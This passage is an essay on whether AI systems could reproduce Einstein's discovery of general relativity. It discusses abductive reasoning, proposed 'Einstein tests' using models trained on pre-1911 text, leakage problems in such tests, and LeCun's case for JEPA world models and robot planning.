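By 1912 Einstein had worked out that gravity should bend light and slow clocks, and that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, identified the right tool, the Riemann curvature tensor. In 1913 they used it to derive an expression almost identical to the one in the final theory. But as Zahavy recounts, they made a wrong assumption about weak, unchanging gravitational fields, which led them to conclude that their expression did not reduce to Newton's law for such fields. They rejected it and instead published ten complicated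 equations with no clear geometric meaning.

Einstein defended those equations for two years. By the summer of 1915 he knew that they gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and could not account for rotation. In November he sent the Prussian Academy four papers in four weeks, knowing that the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same problem. The third paper explained Mercury's orbit, and the fourth, on 25 November, gave the final equations:

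Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime. The metric gᵢₖ defines distances and times, and Rᵢₖ and R are measures of curvature calculated from it. On the right, Tᵢₖ describes the energy, momentum and pressure of matter, and κ is a constant.

There was little observational evidence that a new theory of gravity was needed. The one known discrepancy was that Mercury's orbit turned 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law predicted. Mercury circles the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the error was less than one ten-millionth of the angle the planet covered. Astronomers attributed it to an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan.

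### Zahavy's argument

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, used this history in *LLMs can't jump* (January 2026) to argue that a language model could not have invented general relativity. He adopts a classification of reasoning by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce:

- **Deduction** applies a rule to a case. All planets move in ellipses and Mars is a planet, so Mars moves in an ellipse.
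- **Induction** generalises from many cases. Every planet that astronomers have tracked moves in an ellipse, so planets in general probably do.
- **Abduction** infers an explanation for a surprising fact. Uranus strays from its predicted path and an unseen planet would explain this, so there may be an unseen planet.

Astronomers used that last piece of reasoning to find Neptune in 1846. Similar reasoning led them to propose another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist, so an abduction is only a guess until somebody tests it.

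Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction. He accepts that a model could plausibly have derived general relativity from the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915, and could have caught the 1913 mistake by dropping assumptions one at a time. But in his view, it could not have come up with the assumptions themselves. They can't be deduced, because deduction starts from them, and induction would not supply them either, because it needs data that disagree with the old theory. A system trained to reduce its prediction error would have found that the error of Newton's theory was already close to zero, so nothing would have pushed it towards curved spacetime. If it had responded to the anomaly in Mercury's orbit at all, it might well have proposed an unseen planet, as astronomers did.

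Zahavy argues that Einstein got past this by imagining what it feels like to fall. Zahavy calls this "manipulative abduction", or forming a hypothesis by acting on a mental model of a situation. Because a language model has words for falling but no experience of it, he calls it "structurally incapable" of the step. He proposes a world model in which an AI system could carry out such thought experiments. *Einstein World Models* (2026) similarly proposes letting a language model call up generated videos as it reasons.

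By July, Zahavy had narrowed the claim. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he concedes that language models can do ordinary abduction, choosing the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He denies that they can invent a cause for which language has no template yet. This claim is more plausible than the original but harder to test, because once a machine has put a new principle into words, a critic can nearly always find some precedent in its training text. Einstein had precedents too, including Galileo's work on falling bodies and Ernst Mach's on inertia.

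### Whether there was an error to learn from

Zahavy is probably right that a program fitted to planetary positions would not have found general relativity. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits did not even find Newton's law. But a language model trained on the physics literature of 1907 would have learned from arguments about the ether, absolute space and whether forces act at a distance. The tiny error in Newton's predictions would have had almost no effect on its training.

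Einstein was troubled that gravity acted instantly across empty space in Newton's theory, while electromagnetism worked through fields. He was not responding to a prediction error either. Zahavy accepts that a modern AI system could find a contradiction like this in the literature, much as it finds a bug in a program. He even counts the next step, proposing a field theory of gravity modeled on Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism, as deduction. But he objects that someone who knows two theories conflict still doesn't know which assumption to replace, or with what.

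Shalyt and colleagues suggest how contradictions might also guide the repair. A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from fixed axioms. Their proposed system would instead adopt temporary axioms, use symbolic software to deduce their consequences, and change the axioms whenever the consequences contradicted the data or one another. Contradictions would guide these changes as prediction error guides ordinary training. This is only a proposal, but reinforcement learning already trains models using only judgments of right or wrong, so the lack of a smooth error to reduce is not a fundamental obstacle.

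But consistency alone would not have been enough to lead to general relativity. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström developed a theory of gravity that also removed the conflict with special relativity. It predicted that gravity would not bend starlight, but nobody had yet measured this. It also predicted the wrong motion for Mercury, but astronomers could still attribute the discrepancy to something else. A system that looked only for contradictions might have stopped at Nordström's theory.

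Einstein kept going because he wanted laws that take the same form for all observers, however they move. Leslie (2026), in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*, compares such convictions to search heuristics, or rules of thumb for where to look. He also cites Michael Faraday, whose religious belief in the unity of nature led him to look for connections between forces. Zahavy also thinks an inventive machine may need strong beliefs about how the world should be. Choosing the right beliefs would be much harder than giving them to a machine, which would be easy. Einstein's belief in unity later kept him working for about thirty years on a unified field theory, without success.

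Mercury's orbit helped convince Einstein that his 1913 equations were wrong, and it gave him a check on the new ones. Shalyt and colleagues are right that he did not build the theory from data about Mercury, but he used those data much as an AI system uses a verifier, and a machine in his position could have done the same.

### Whether the step requires a body

Zahavy's evidence that the step requires physical sensation is mainly Einstein's description of how he thought, which is good evidence about Einstein but weak evidence that no other route exists. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) points to another route, which Richard Feynman worked out later. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, assumed that a massless particle with two units of spin carries gravity, and reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction. His derivation shows that one can reach the equations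 without imagining a fall, but not that a machine could have taken his route in 1915, because he already knew the answer and quantum field theory did not exist then.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* also discusses the idea that a language model can draw on people's experience because people have already given its words meaning. This seems right for the elevator thought experiment. Books in 1907 described how things fall, and Newton's mechanics is enough to work out that everything in an accelerating box drops at the same rate. Einstein's contribution was to decide that this was a fact about what gravity is and not a coincidence. Nobody has shown that such a decision requires having felt one's own weight.

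Experiments on abduction have tested smaller steps. Sun and Saparov (2025) made up simple worlds and asked models for the simplest hypothesis that explained a set of observations. The models did reasonably well, but their performance dropped sharply as the worlds became more complex. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides Zahavy's jump into four steps and tests the first two on 14 models, using 259 problems. Several models abandoned their usual answer when the stated constraints ruled it out, and found the correct one. Einstein had to do something similar when he gave up absolute time. But the models were given the constraints, whereas Einstein had to decide for himself what a theory of gravity should satisfy.

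Newer systems have also passed a test that Zahavy cited. He described the ARC puzzles as requiring an abductive leap, because the solver must infer a hidden rule from a handful of examples, though he thought they left out the physical side. The best models now score almost 100% on ARC-AGI-3, where the player must also discover the rules by acting. In the LongChang experiments, Astra devised a collision between two red balls to decide between two explanations of a colour change. Both achievements involve familiar kinds of rule, so they do not refute his narrower claim, but they make it less likely that language models lack the mechanism entirely.

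Zahavy wrote that the jump is necessary in every discipline, which includes mathematics. AI systems have since proved the Riemann hypothesis and hundreds of lesser results, but in his scheme, proving a stated conjecture from accepted axioms counts as deduction, however inventive the proof is. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) extends his question to mathematics by describing four routes to new ideas, and leaves open whether they are all abduction in Peirce's sense. If some are not, AI systems might come up with important new mathematical concepts without doing what Zahavy says they can't.

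### Choosing the right question

Shalyt and colleagues, who share much of Zahavy's diagnosis, think AI can already be creative. They cite "move 37", a highly unconventional move by the Go program AlphaGo, and OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's conjecture about distances in the plane. They argue that a system can easily produce novel ideas if it can search through enormous numbers of them. In their view, AI still lacks the skill of posing the right question or choosing the right principle, which means judging how much an idea could explain, how hard it will be to develop and whether anyone could test it.

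They give two reasons why models are bad at this. Physicists rarely write down how they choose problems, so models have little text to learn it from. Training also favours what most experts find plausible, and a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts at first. A person can hold on to such an idea anyway. Johannes Bednorz and Karl Müller, for example, worked against prevailing expectations for years before they discovered a new class of superconductors.

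Persistence is easier to supply than judgement about which ideas to pursue. A developer can keep an agent working on an unpopular idea for as long as the money lasts. OpenAI did something similar with the Navier–Stokes problem when it assigned teams of agents to both possible answers. But a physicist looking for a new principle has many candidates and cannot spend ten years on each. A developer could try to train the judgement by reinforcement learning, but the reward would have to reflect how useful an idea turned out to be, which may take decades to find out.

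Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar objection in a 2025 essay. He had been a straight-A student but found he was a mediocre researcher, because school had taught him to answer questions that other people set. He thinks AI developers are building models with the same limitation. For a scientific breakthrough, he wrote, "We need a B student who sees and questions what everyone else missed."

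The analogy is loose, since Einstein had excellent marks in mathematics and physics. Models can also now do more than repeat what experts believe. A model that disproves a famous conjecture contradicts expert opinion, and a proof checker rewards a valid disproof as readily as a valid proof. But Wolf regards move 37 as a brilliant answer to a question defined by the rules of Go, and OpenAI's model likewise answered a question that Erdős had posed. There is less evidence that AI systems can find important questions themselves. Among systems in real laboratories, Qiushi Engine comes closest. It started from a broad theme and chose its own optics experiment, but its result was modest.

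Wolf suggested testing this skill with a recent discovery that is not in a model's training data, to see whether the model starts generating the right questions. This test could use a strong model with modern training. Suitable discoveries are hard to find, because advances like special relativity are rare and published papers often contain hints of a result well before it appears.

### The Einstein test

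At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis suggested testing a system by training it on all human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He expects a system to pass within ten years, according to El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026). Elon Musk objected that this would be a test for superintelligence, because Einstein was far above ordinary human ability.

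The test has a great practical advantage over Altman's example, quantum gravity, because scientists have already done the experiments. Astronomers have confirmed the bending of starlight many times since 1919, as Science 2.0 notes, so examiners could check the answer immediately.

The 1911 cutoff is a problem, however, because Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907 and used it again in a 1911 paper on the bending of light. A complete library up to 1911 would therefore contain the idea that Zahavy says a language model could not come up with. The system would still have to find the right equations, which took Einstein four more years, but Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly do that. Ending the library in 1906 would test his claim much better, because it would include special relativity but not the equivalence principle.

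The computer scientist David Harel and four colleagues have designed a more elaborate version, which they call the Einstein Test:

1. The developers submit their system's design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts secretly chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that was available before it.
3. The system trains on this material, and the testers tell it which problems puzzled scientists at the time.
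4. The system may ask for experiments. The testers supply the results if the experiment was possible in that period. Otherwise the system can design its own method, and the testers have to carry it out.
5. The run ends when the system gives an answer or gives up. To pass, the answer must be formally equivalent to the historical discovery or go beyond it.

Keeping the choice secret is an improvement, because developers cannot prepare a system specifically for general relativity. The rule about equivalence is also sensible, since a system that took Feynman's route would pass. But the rule can be harsh, because a system that produced Nordström's theory from the evidence available in 1913 would fail despite having done very respectable physics. Harel and his colleagues leave several matters for later, including time limits and how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce.

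Both versions require a system that has never read about the discovery, and telling a modern model to forget it does not work well. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) instructed three older models to ignore everything after a given date. On questions that depended on later events only indirectly, as a physics problem would, the models gave the answer appropriate to the date between 39% and 62% of the time. Better prompts raised this to between 59% and 71%. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its score from 51% to 25%, possibly because the reasoning brought up later facts, which matters here because deriving general relativity would take a lot of reasoning.

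Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, instead disguised landmark results as puzzles without the technical vocabulary and asked models to reconstruct the solutions. This method works with any model, but a strong one may recognise a famous idea even in plain language.

### Models trained on old text

The cleanest method is to train a new model on old text alone, and several teams have done so. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick et al., 2026) compares some of these models, including the paper's own TypewriterLM, with Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. The table gives the results for the three largest old-text models tested.

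| Model | Parameters | Training text | Text ends | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | Modern text | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Guessing would get about 25%. On the harder questions, GPT-1900 does no better than that, and TypewriterLM does only slightly better. (Unfamiliar modern wording may account for part of the gap.)

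GPT-1900 is part of Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis, which Shalyt and colleagues cite as an attempt at Hassabis's test. Hla trained the model on old books, then on physics texts, and then by reinforcement learning on problems about contradictions in physics. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports a score of 0.58 for one version on Hla's physics evaluation and calls a later version the best. Hla also made a model whose training text ends in 1905. According to mhla's *GPT-1905*, that text covers Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity, so the model would have to discover special relativity before it could start on general relativity.

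Talkie and TypewriterLM are not really attempts at the test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) quotes Hassabis's question but reports no experiment on relativity. Talkie could not be used for the test anyway, because general relativity was famous well before 1930. The paper's most interesting experiment was on computer programming, which did not exist in 1930. The researchers gave models trained on old text a few example Python programs and asked for new ones. The models wrote some correct programs, but these were all single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly but steadily with model size.

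Luo and colleagues mention the Einstein test as a use for models like their TypewriterLM, which they tested on history, general language and school science. Its training text is not well suited to physics. Nearly 98% comes from one collection of digitised books, most of the text dates from the nineteenth century, and the one source devoted to scientific papers supplies 0.13%. All of it is in English, whereas Einstein published in German.

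### Leaks, hints and generous marking

Even these models have learned some facts from after their cutoff dates. An early version of talkie could name the American president in 1936, and the current one can still give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. GPT-1900 had a similar problem. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard model's training text included some material from after 1900. Hla then built a version from cleaner data.

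Later information gets into the training data through modern introductions and footnotes in old books, and through library records that sometimes give the wrong date. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a long-running series that the library had dated by its first year. This kind of error is particularly worrying for physics, because many journals that existed in 1911 later printed articles about general relativity, and one such article could ruin the test.

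Luo and colleagues also asked the models about historical events. TypewriterLM and talkie showed knowledge of fewer than 1% of the events after their cutoffs, but they could not recall most of the events before their cutoffs either. The result therefore doesn't rule out later text in the training data, because a fact can be in that data and influence a model even if the model can't recall it when asked.

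Fine-tuning is another source of leaks. Developers usually use a stronger model to teach a model to hold a conversation, and the stronger models are modern. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and an earlier version of talkie started writing in the numbered lists typical of web articles. A judge trained on texts about relativity could just as easily reward sentences that sound relativistic. Luo and colleagues avoided most of this leakage by allowing only responses made of words from an old source passage and a short list of common words such as "the".

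People can accidentally reveal the answer in the prompt. If examiners ask, "What would an observer in a falling elevator conclude about gravity?", they have already done Einstein's most original thinking for the model. Harel and his colleagues warn about this, but it is hard to avoid, because anyone listing the important puzzles of 1911 is influenced by knowing which ones later proved important. Hla's training on contradictions has the same weakness. It might teach a model to resolve contradictions, but somebody has already picked them out.

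Marking a model's answers is difficult because the examiners already know general relativity. If a model wrote that "gravity and acceleration are of one nature", a generous examiner might see the equivalence principle in it, though no prediction follows from the sentence. The strictness of the marking made a large difference on the history questions, where one version of TypewriterLM got 20.3% of the events before its cutoff right under a relaxed standard, but 6.2% when it also had to give the correct year. For general relativity, a strict examiner could ask for the extra 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit and for the angle by which the Sun bends starlight.

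### Why old text is too scarce

The greatest obstacle is that the models are weak, and there may not be enough old text to make them strong. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of text from before 1931. They think this would be enough to train a model similar to the original ChatGPT of 2022, which could not do physics research. The supply of text up to 1911 is also fixed, and it would be smaller.

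The text is also poor in quality, because software transcribes the pages from scans and makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcribers make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts.

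Reinforcement learning could make up for some of the missing text. A developer could take a model trained on old text and train it further on thousands of math problems that have checkable answers and don't mention modern physics. But this only works if the model can already solve some of the problems, and a model that guesses on school science questions might solve very few.

### What a pass or a failure would show

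If a system trained on text up to 1911 produced the field equations, with no hints and no later text leaked into its training data, it would have done something that took Einstein years. This result would not refute Zahavy unless the training text ended earlier, before the equivalence principle. It would also be weak evidence about whether the system can choose its own problems, because the examiners would have given it the problem of gravity, knowing that a solution existed.

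A failure by any of today's models trained only on old text would show almost nothing. A school pupil who cannot answer the science questions would fail too, and nobody would draw conclusions from that about the limits of the human brain. Failure by a much stronger model would be more informative, but nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find general relativity. Examiners would need to see many attempts at several breakthroughs before concluding that a machine lacks something the best physicists have.

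Shalyt and colleagues also consider the possibility that AI systems can rediscover old theories and find simple laws in artificial worlds, but still discover nothing comparable about the real world. They suggest that this might be partly due to physics itself, because the remaining theories may be too complicated for anyone to guess from simple principles, or impossible to test.

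## World models learned from video and action

Zahavy wants to give AI systems a world model for thought experiments, while LeCun thinks a machine needs one for almost everything people do. LeCun proposed his preferred design in 2022, left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop it. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 but still had no product and only about a dozen staff in June, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). LeCun accepts that language models are getting very good at writing code, but he says this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", as quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

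He argues that errors build up as a language model writes, that text contains too little data, and that it leaves out too much about the physical world. Any of these could be right even if the others are wrong.

### Errors that build up

LeCun presented the argument about errors in talks in 2023. He assumed that each token a language model writes has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good, and that these errors are independent. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.001, the probability is about 37% for an answer of 1,000 tokens and about one in 22,000 for an answer of 10,000 tokens.

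The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are poor. Errors tend to cluster, because a model that misunderstands a problem gets many tokens wrong. An average of one error per answer can mean that one answer in ten has ten errors and the other nine have none.

A model can also correct itself. If it repairs 99% of its errors, the effective error rate falls from 0.001 to 0.00001. It then gets 99% of 1,000-token answers right, and still gets 37% of 100,000-token answers right.

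LeCun's formula implies that longer answers are less likely to be right. But the models Yang tested solved many more problems when they could write longer answers. The best public models also now complete some software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. The argument still applies when nothing reveals a mistake, but it doesn't set a general limit on systems that write one token at a time.

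Accumulating errors are also a problem for LeCun's own approach. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, lists them as an obstacle to long-range planning with a world model. To limit them, the paper's robot takes a new picture after every action and plans again, much as a coding agent runs its program and reads the error message.

### Sixty terabytes of text

LeCun compares the data used to train a language model with the data a small child takes in. A typical model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes at three bytes per token, as Kiến Thức calculates. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, the child has received 115 terabytes through the eyes alone. LeCun puts both totals at about 100 terabytes, allowing for up to 30 trillion tokens, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*.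 He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

Bytes measure how much storage a signal takes up, not how much anyone can learn from it. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. Text is far more concentrated, because people have already observed and summarised what it describes. The sentence "Planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus" takes up 50 bytes, which the optic nerves would carry in 25 millionths of a second, but a child could watch the sky for years without working out that fact.

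Children born blind receive none of these 115 terabytes and still develop normal intelligence, so the amount of visual data can't be what matters most. But they also learn a great deal through touch, hearing and movement, so this doesn't show that text is enough.

V-JEPA 2 is further evidence against the comparison. It trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, but a robot using it grasped a box in only a quarter of trials. These hours are only roughly comparable to a child's, because the video was low-resolution and the model could not act on what it saw. Even so, if so much video produces so much less skill than a toddler has, the difference must come largely from how the child learns or from what evolution has built into the brain.

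### What text leaves out

The argument about missing knowledge is the strongest of the three. People seldom write down what everyone can see, such as how a half-full bottle wobbles before it falls. In an interview that Tech Times quotes, LeCun said language models "are limited to the discrete world of text" and can't predict the consequences of their actions.

Many leading models now also train on images, so the first part of this is out of date. Text also contains more about the visible world than one might expect. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, compared how text models and image models group the same scenes. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, they found the ten most similar pictures according to an image model and the ten most similar captions according to a text model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped.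 The overlap was 15.4% for Qwen2.5-72B, a 72-billion-parameter language model, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

A text model with only 109 million parameters reached 18.4%. It was trained to give similar encodings to paired texts that described the same picture. LeCun can fairly say that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to learn this kind of similarity. But the small model also trained only on text, although the pictures determined which texts were paired, so the experiment is better evidence against next-token prediction than against learning from text. It also tests whether a model can recognize that two scenes are alike, which is much easier than predicting what will happen next in either.

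Robots are a more direct test. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. DeepMind develops its robot models from Gemini, so the kind of large model LeCun calls a dead end can be a good starting point for physical work. It also needs robot data, which supports LeCun's claim that text alone is not enough.

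### Predicting encodings instead of pixels

Predicting the next frame of a video is much harder than predicting the next token of text, because a language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but there are too many possible frames to list. If a leaf might blow left or right, a model trained to minimise its average pixel error will predict a blur between the two. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts embeddings instead of pixels. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input.

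V-JEPA 2 learned from video as follows:

1. The training software cuts a clip into small patches and hides some of them.
2. An encoder turns the visible patches into encodings.
3. A predictor receives these encodings and the positions of the hidden patches, and predicts the encodings of the hidden patches.
4. A second encoder processes the whole clip to produce the encodings that the predictor should have predicted.
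5. The software adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

The loss is

L = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

Here x is the clip with patches missing and y is the complete clip. E is the first encoder, P is the predictor and Δ marks the hidden positions. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences over the hidden patches only. Ē is the second encoder, whose parameters are a moving average of the first encoder's. "sg" stands for "stop-gradient", which keeps the target fixed while the software adjusts the other parts.

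The predictor doesn't have to reproduce each blade of grass, so the encoder can drop unpredictable details. But this freedom also allows collapse, in which the encoder gives every input the same encoding. Every prediction is then correct and the loss is zero, but the encodings contain no information. The stop-gradient and the slowly changing second encoder make collapse much less likely.

LeWorldModel, which LeCun and colleagues released in March 2026, instead adds a second term to the loss. This term pushes the encodings towards a bell-shaped distribution, which they can't have if they are all the same. Agenda Digitale's *World model su GPU* reports that the model has 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours. The model planned a task in about a second, compared with 47 seconds for an earlier world model.

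### Planning with a robot arm

A model that fills in missing patches can't yet choose an action, so Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video. The predictor takes the encoding of the current frame, the position of the robot's gripper and a proposed movement, and predicts the encoding of the next frame.

To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The system tries 800 possible movements in the model and measures how far each predicted encoding is from the encoding of the photograph. It generates new candidates similar to the best ones and repeats the process, for ten rounds in all. The robot carries out the best movement and takes a new picture, and the system plans the next movement from there. Each movement takes 16 seconds to plan.

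Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, and ran each task ten times in each one. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
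| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for a system that had no practice in either laboratory and no training on these tasks, but people gave the robot considerable help. For the last two tasks, they also supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, with the object in the gripper and then near its destination, which broke the task into steps. That may be why the robot did better at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

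### AMI's hierarchy and Meta's scaling law

AMI Labs has since worked on making the system find the intermediate steps itself. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several world models. Each level predicts twice as far ahead per step as the one below, so with three levels, one prediction at the top covers four steps at the bottom. This leaves fewer predictions in which errors can build up. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and the levels below treat points on that route as smaller goals.

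In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18% of trials with one level, 39% with two and 73% with three, but only 63% with four. In a block-pushing task, three levels did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data.

The upper levels kept the robot's position in the maze but lost the position of its legs, which changes quickly. This is what LeCun hopes abstraction will do. On videos of real robots in many rooms, however, the basic method's encoder represented the room but not the robot, because the background was easier to predict than the arm, and planning failed completely. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training the model to infer the action between two successive encodings. They compared its plans with the paths that human operators had taken in the recordings, but did not run the plans on a real robot.

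A team at Meta has tested a larger model on real robots. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models with up to eight billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 types of robot. Their loss follows a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

C is the training computation, E is the loss that no amount of computation removes, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. The exponent changes as computation increases, whereas in the simplest scaling laws it is fixed. The robots worked from a single photograph of the goal, and larger models did better at grasping, lifting and placing objects. Models with at least two billion parameters kept the gripper closed after picking something up, while smaller ones often opened it by accident.

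So LeCun's alternative also improves with scale, about as predictably as language models do. This doesn't contradict him, since he objects to scaling language models, not to scaling in general. But we can't choose between the two approaches just by showing that one improves with size.

### Generated worlds

Other developers' world models do generate images. The first version of DeepMind's Genie, from 2024, learned from videos of computer games with no record of which buttons the players had pressed, and inferred a set of possible actions from the videos. Genie 3, from August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can move around in for a few minutes, generating each frame as the user moves. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, focuses on three-dimensional scenes. It has released a product called Atlas to developers, according to the newsletter *Jensen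 Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*.

People can look at a generated world and see what the model got wrong. Developers can also use it to train other AI systems without risking a real robot. But generating every detail takes a lot of computation, and a scene can look convincing even when its physics is wrong.

AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) argues that generative methods do not work well on sensor data because so much of it is unpredictable. Assran and colleagues' comparison supports this. They adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model, to control the same robot arm. It took four minutes to plan each movement and never picked up an object and placed it. But this was one attempt with a 2025 model, by researchers developing the alternative. In John's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* (2026), a Harvard team describes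 a newer system that generates video of an action before the robot carries it out and can apply what it has learned to new tasks.

### What a world model could add to physics

A world model may be most useful to experimental physics when its predictions fail. The models in the LongChang room often missed a strange law. A world model trained on ordinary motion would make a large error when a red ball started to roll with nothing pushing it, and an agent could take that error as a reason to investigate. Better robots could also set up equipment that a computer can't yet control. But Astra often noticed something odd and then stopped investigating too early, and better predictions of how balls roll would not fix that.

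A JEPA might also discard the evidence a physicist needs, because training rewards its encoder for dropping whatever it can't predict. Before 1915, for example, a tiny part of Mercury's motion had no accepted explanation. A model that kept only the predictable part of the orbit would have lost this anomaly. A physicist could avoid this by comparing the model's predictions with the original measurements.

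Physical intuition can also be misleading. When physicists send electrons through two slits one at a time, the electrons gradually build up a pattern of many bands, rather than the two piles that someone who has watched sand fall through two slits would expect. In 1925, Werner Heisenberg made progress on quantum theory by giving up trying to picture electrons orbiting the nucleus. He worked instead with measurable quantities, such as the frequencies of the light that atoms emit.

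The physicist John Bell showed in 1964 that quantum theory's predictions conflict with a whole class of pictures of the world, not just the familiar ones. In a later version of his argument, two particles fly apart, and an experimenter at each end chooses one of two measurements, each with a result of +1 or −1. The four possible pairs of measurements give four correlations. The sum of three of these minus the fourth can't exceed 2 if each particle carries a definite answer to both measurements, and neither experimenter's choice affects the other particle or depends on those answers. Quantum theory allows up to 2√2, or about 2.83, and experiments have found values above 2.

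A world model that gave every object its own definite properties, as everyday experience suggests, could not reproduce these results under the same conditions. A JEPA does not have to represent objects this way, because its encoding is a list of numbers that could describe both particles together. But it would have to learn that description from laboratory data, since it would learn the wrong one from household video. Not all theoretical work needs physical intuition, however. OpenAI's models found their gluon formula in a setting that includes spacetimes with two dimensions of time, for which no video exists.

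Quantum theory also predicts probabilities, which present JEPAs are poorly suited to learning. Nobody can predict when a particular carbon-14 atom will decay, but half of a large sample will decay in about 5,700 years. RoboJEPA predicts a single outcome and trains on the absolute error. The prediction with the smallest average error for one atom over the next year is that it will not decay, so a model trained this way would never learn the half-life. The cross-entropy loss used for language models is lowest when the predicted probability matches the true rate, so training with it would favor learning the half-life. LeCun's 2022 proposal includes an extra variable that can represent different possible outcomes. Researchers could also train a JEPA on counts from large samples, which are much more predictable than single atoms.

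## Learning from experience and from few examples

V-JEPA 2's robot can pick up a cup it has never seen, but it does not get better at this with practice, because the model's parameters, like those of a language model, stay fixed after training. Hassabis complained in January 2026 that today's AI has a "goldfish brain", according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*.

Another common criticism is that models need far more examples than people do. Sutskever considers this the more fundamental problem.

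### What a model can learn without changing its parameters

A model can learn a lot from its context window, the text it can process at once. If a user pastes in a grammar and a word list for a language absent from the training data, the model can start translating. Researchers call this in-context learning. It relies on attention, in which the network compares each new token with the earlier tokens in the window and draws information from the relevant ones. The number of comparisons per token grows with the length of the text, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons in total.

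A model with a long context window may not use everything in it. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes failures in which the prompt contains the evidence but the network does not carry it forward reliably enough to affect the answer.

The harness can also let a model save notes and search them in later sessions. This works well for facts, such as the settings of an instrument or a list of failed experiments. But the model has to choose what to write down before it is clear what will matter, and having a note about how to do something is not the same as being good at it. Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved hidden reasoning as well as notes, which suggests that notes alone can leave out a lot of useful information.

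*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their lives before the illness but cannot form new long-term memories.

### Why new training overwrites old knowledge

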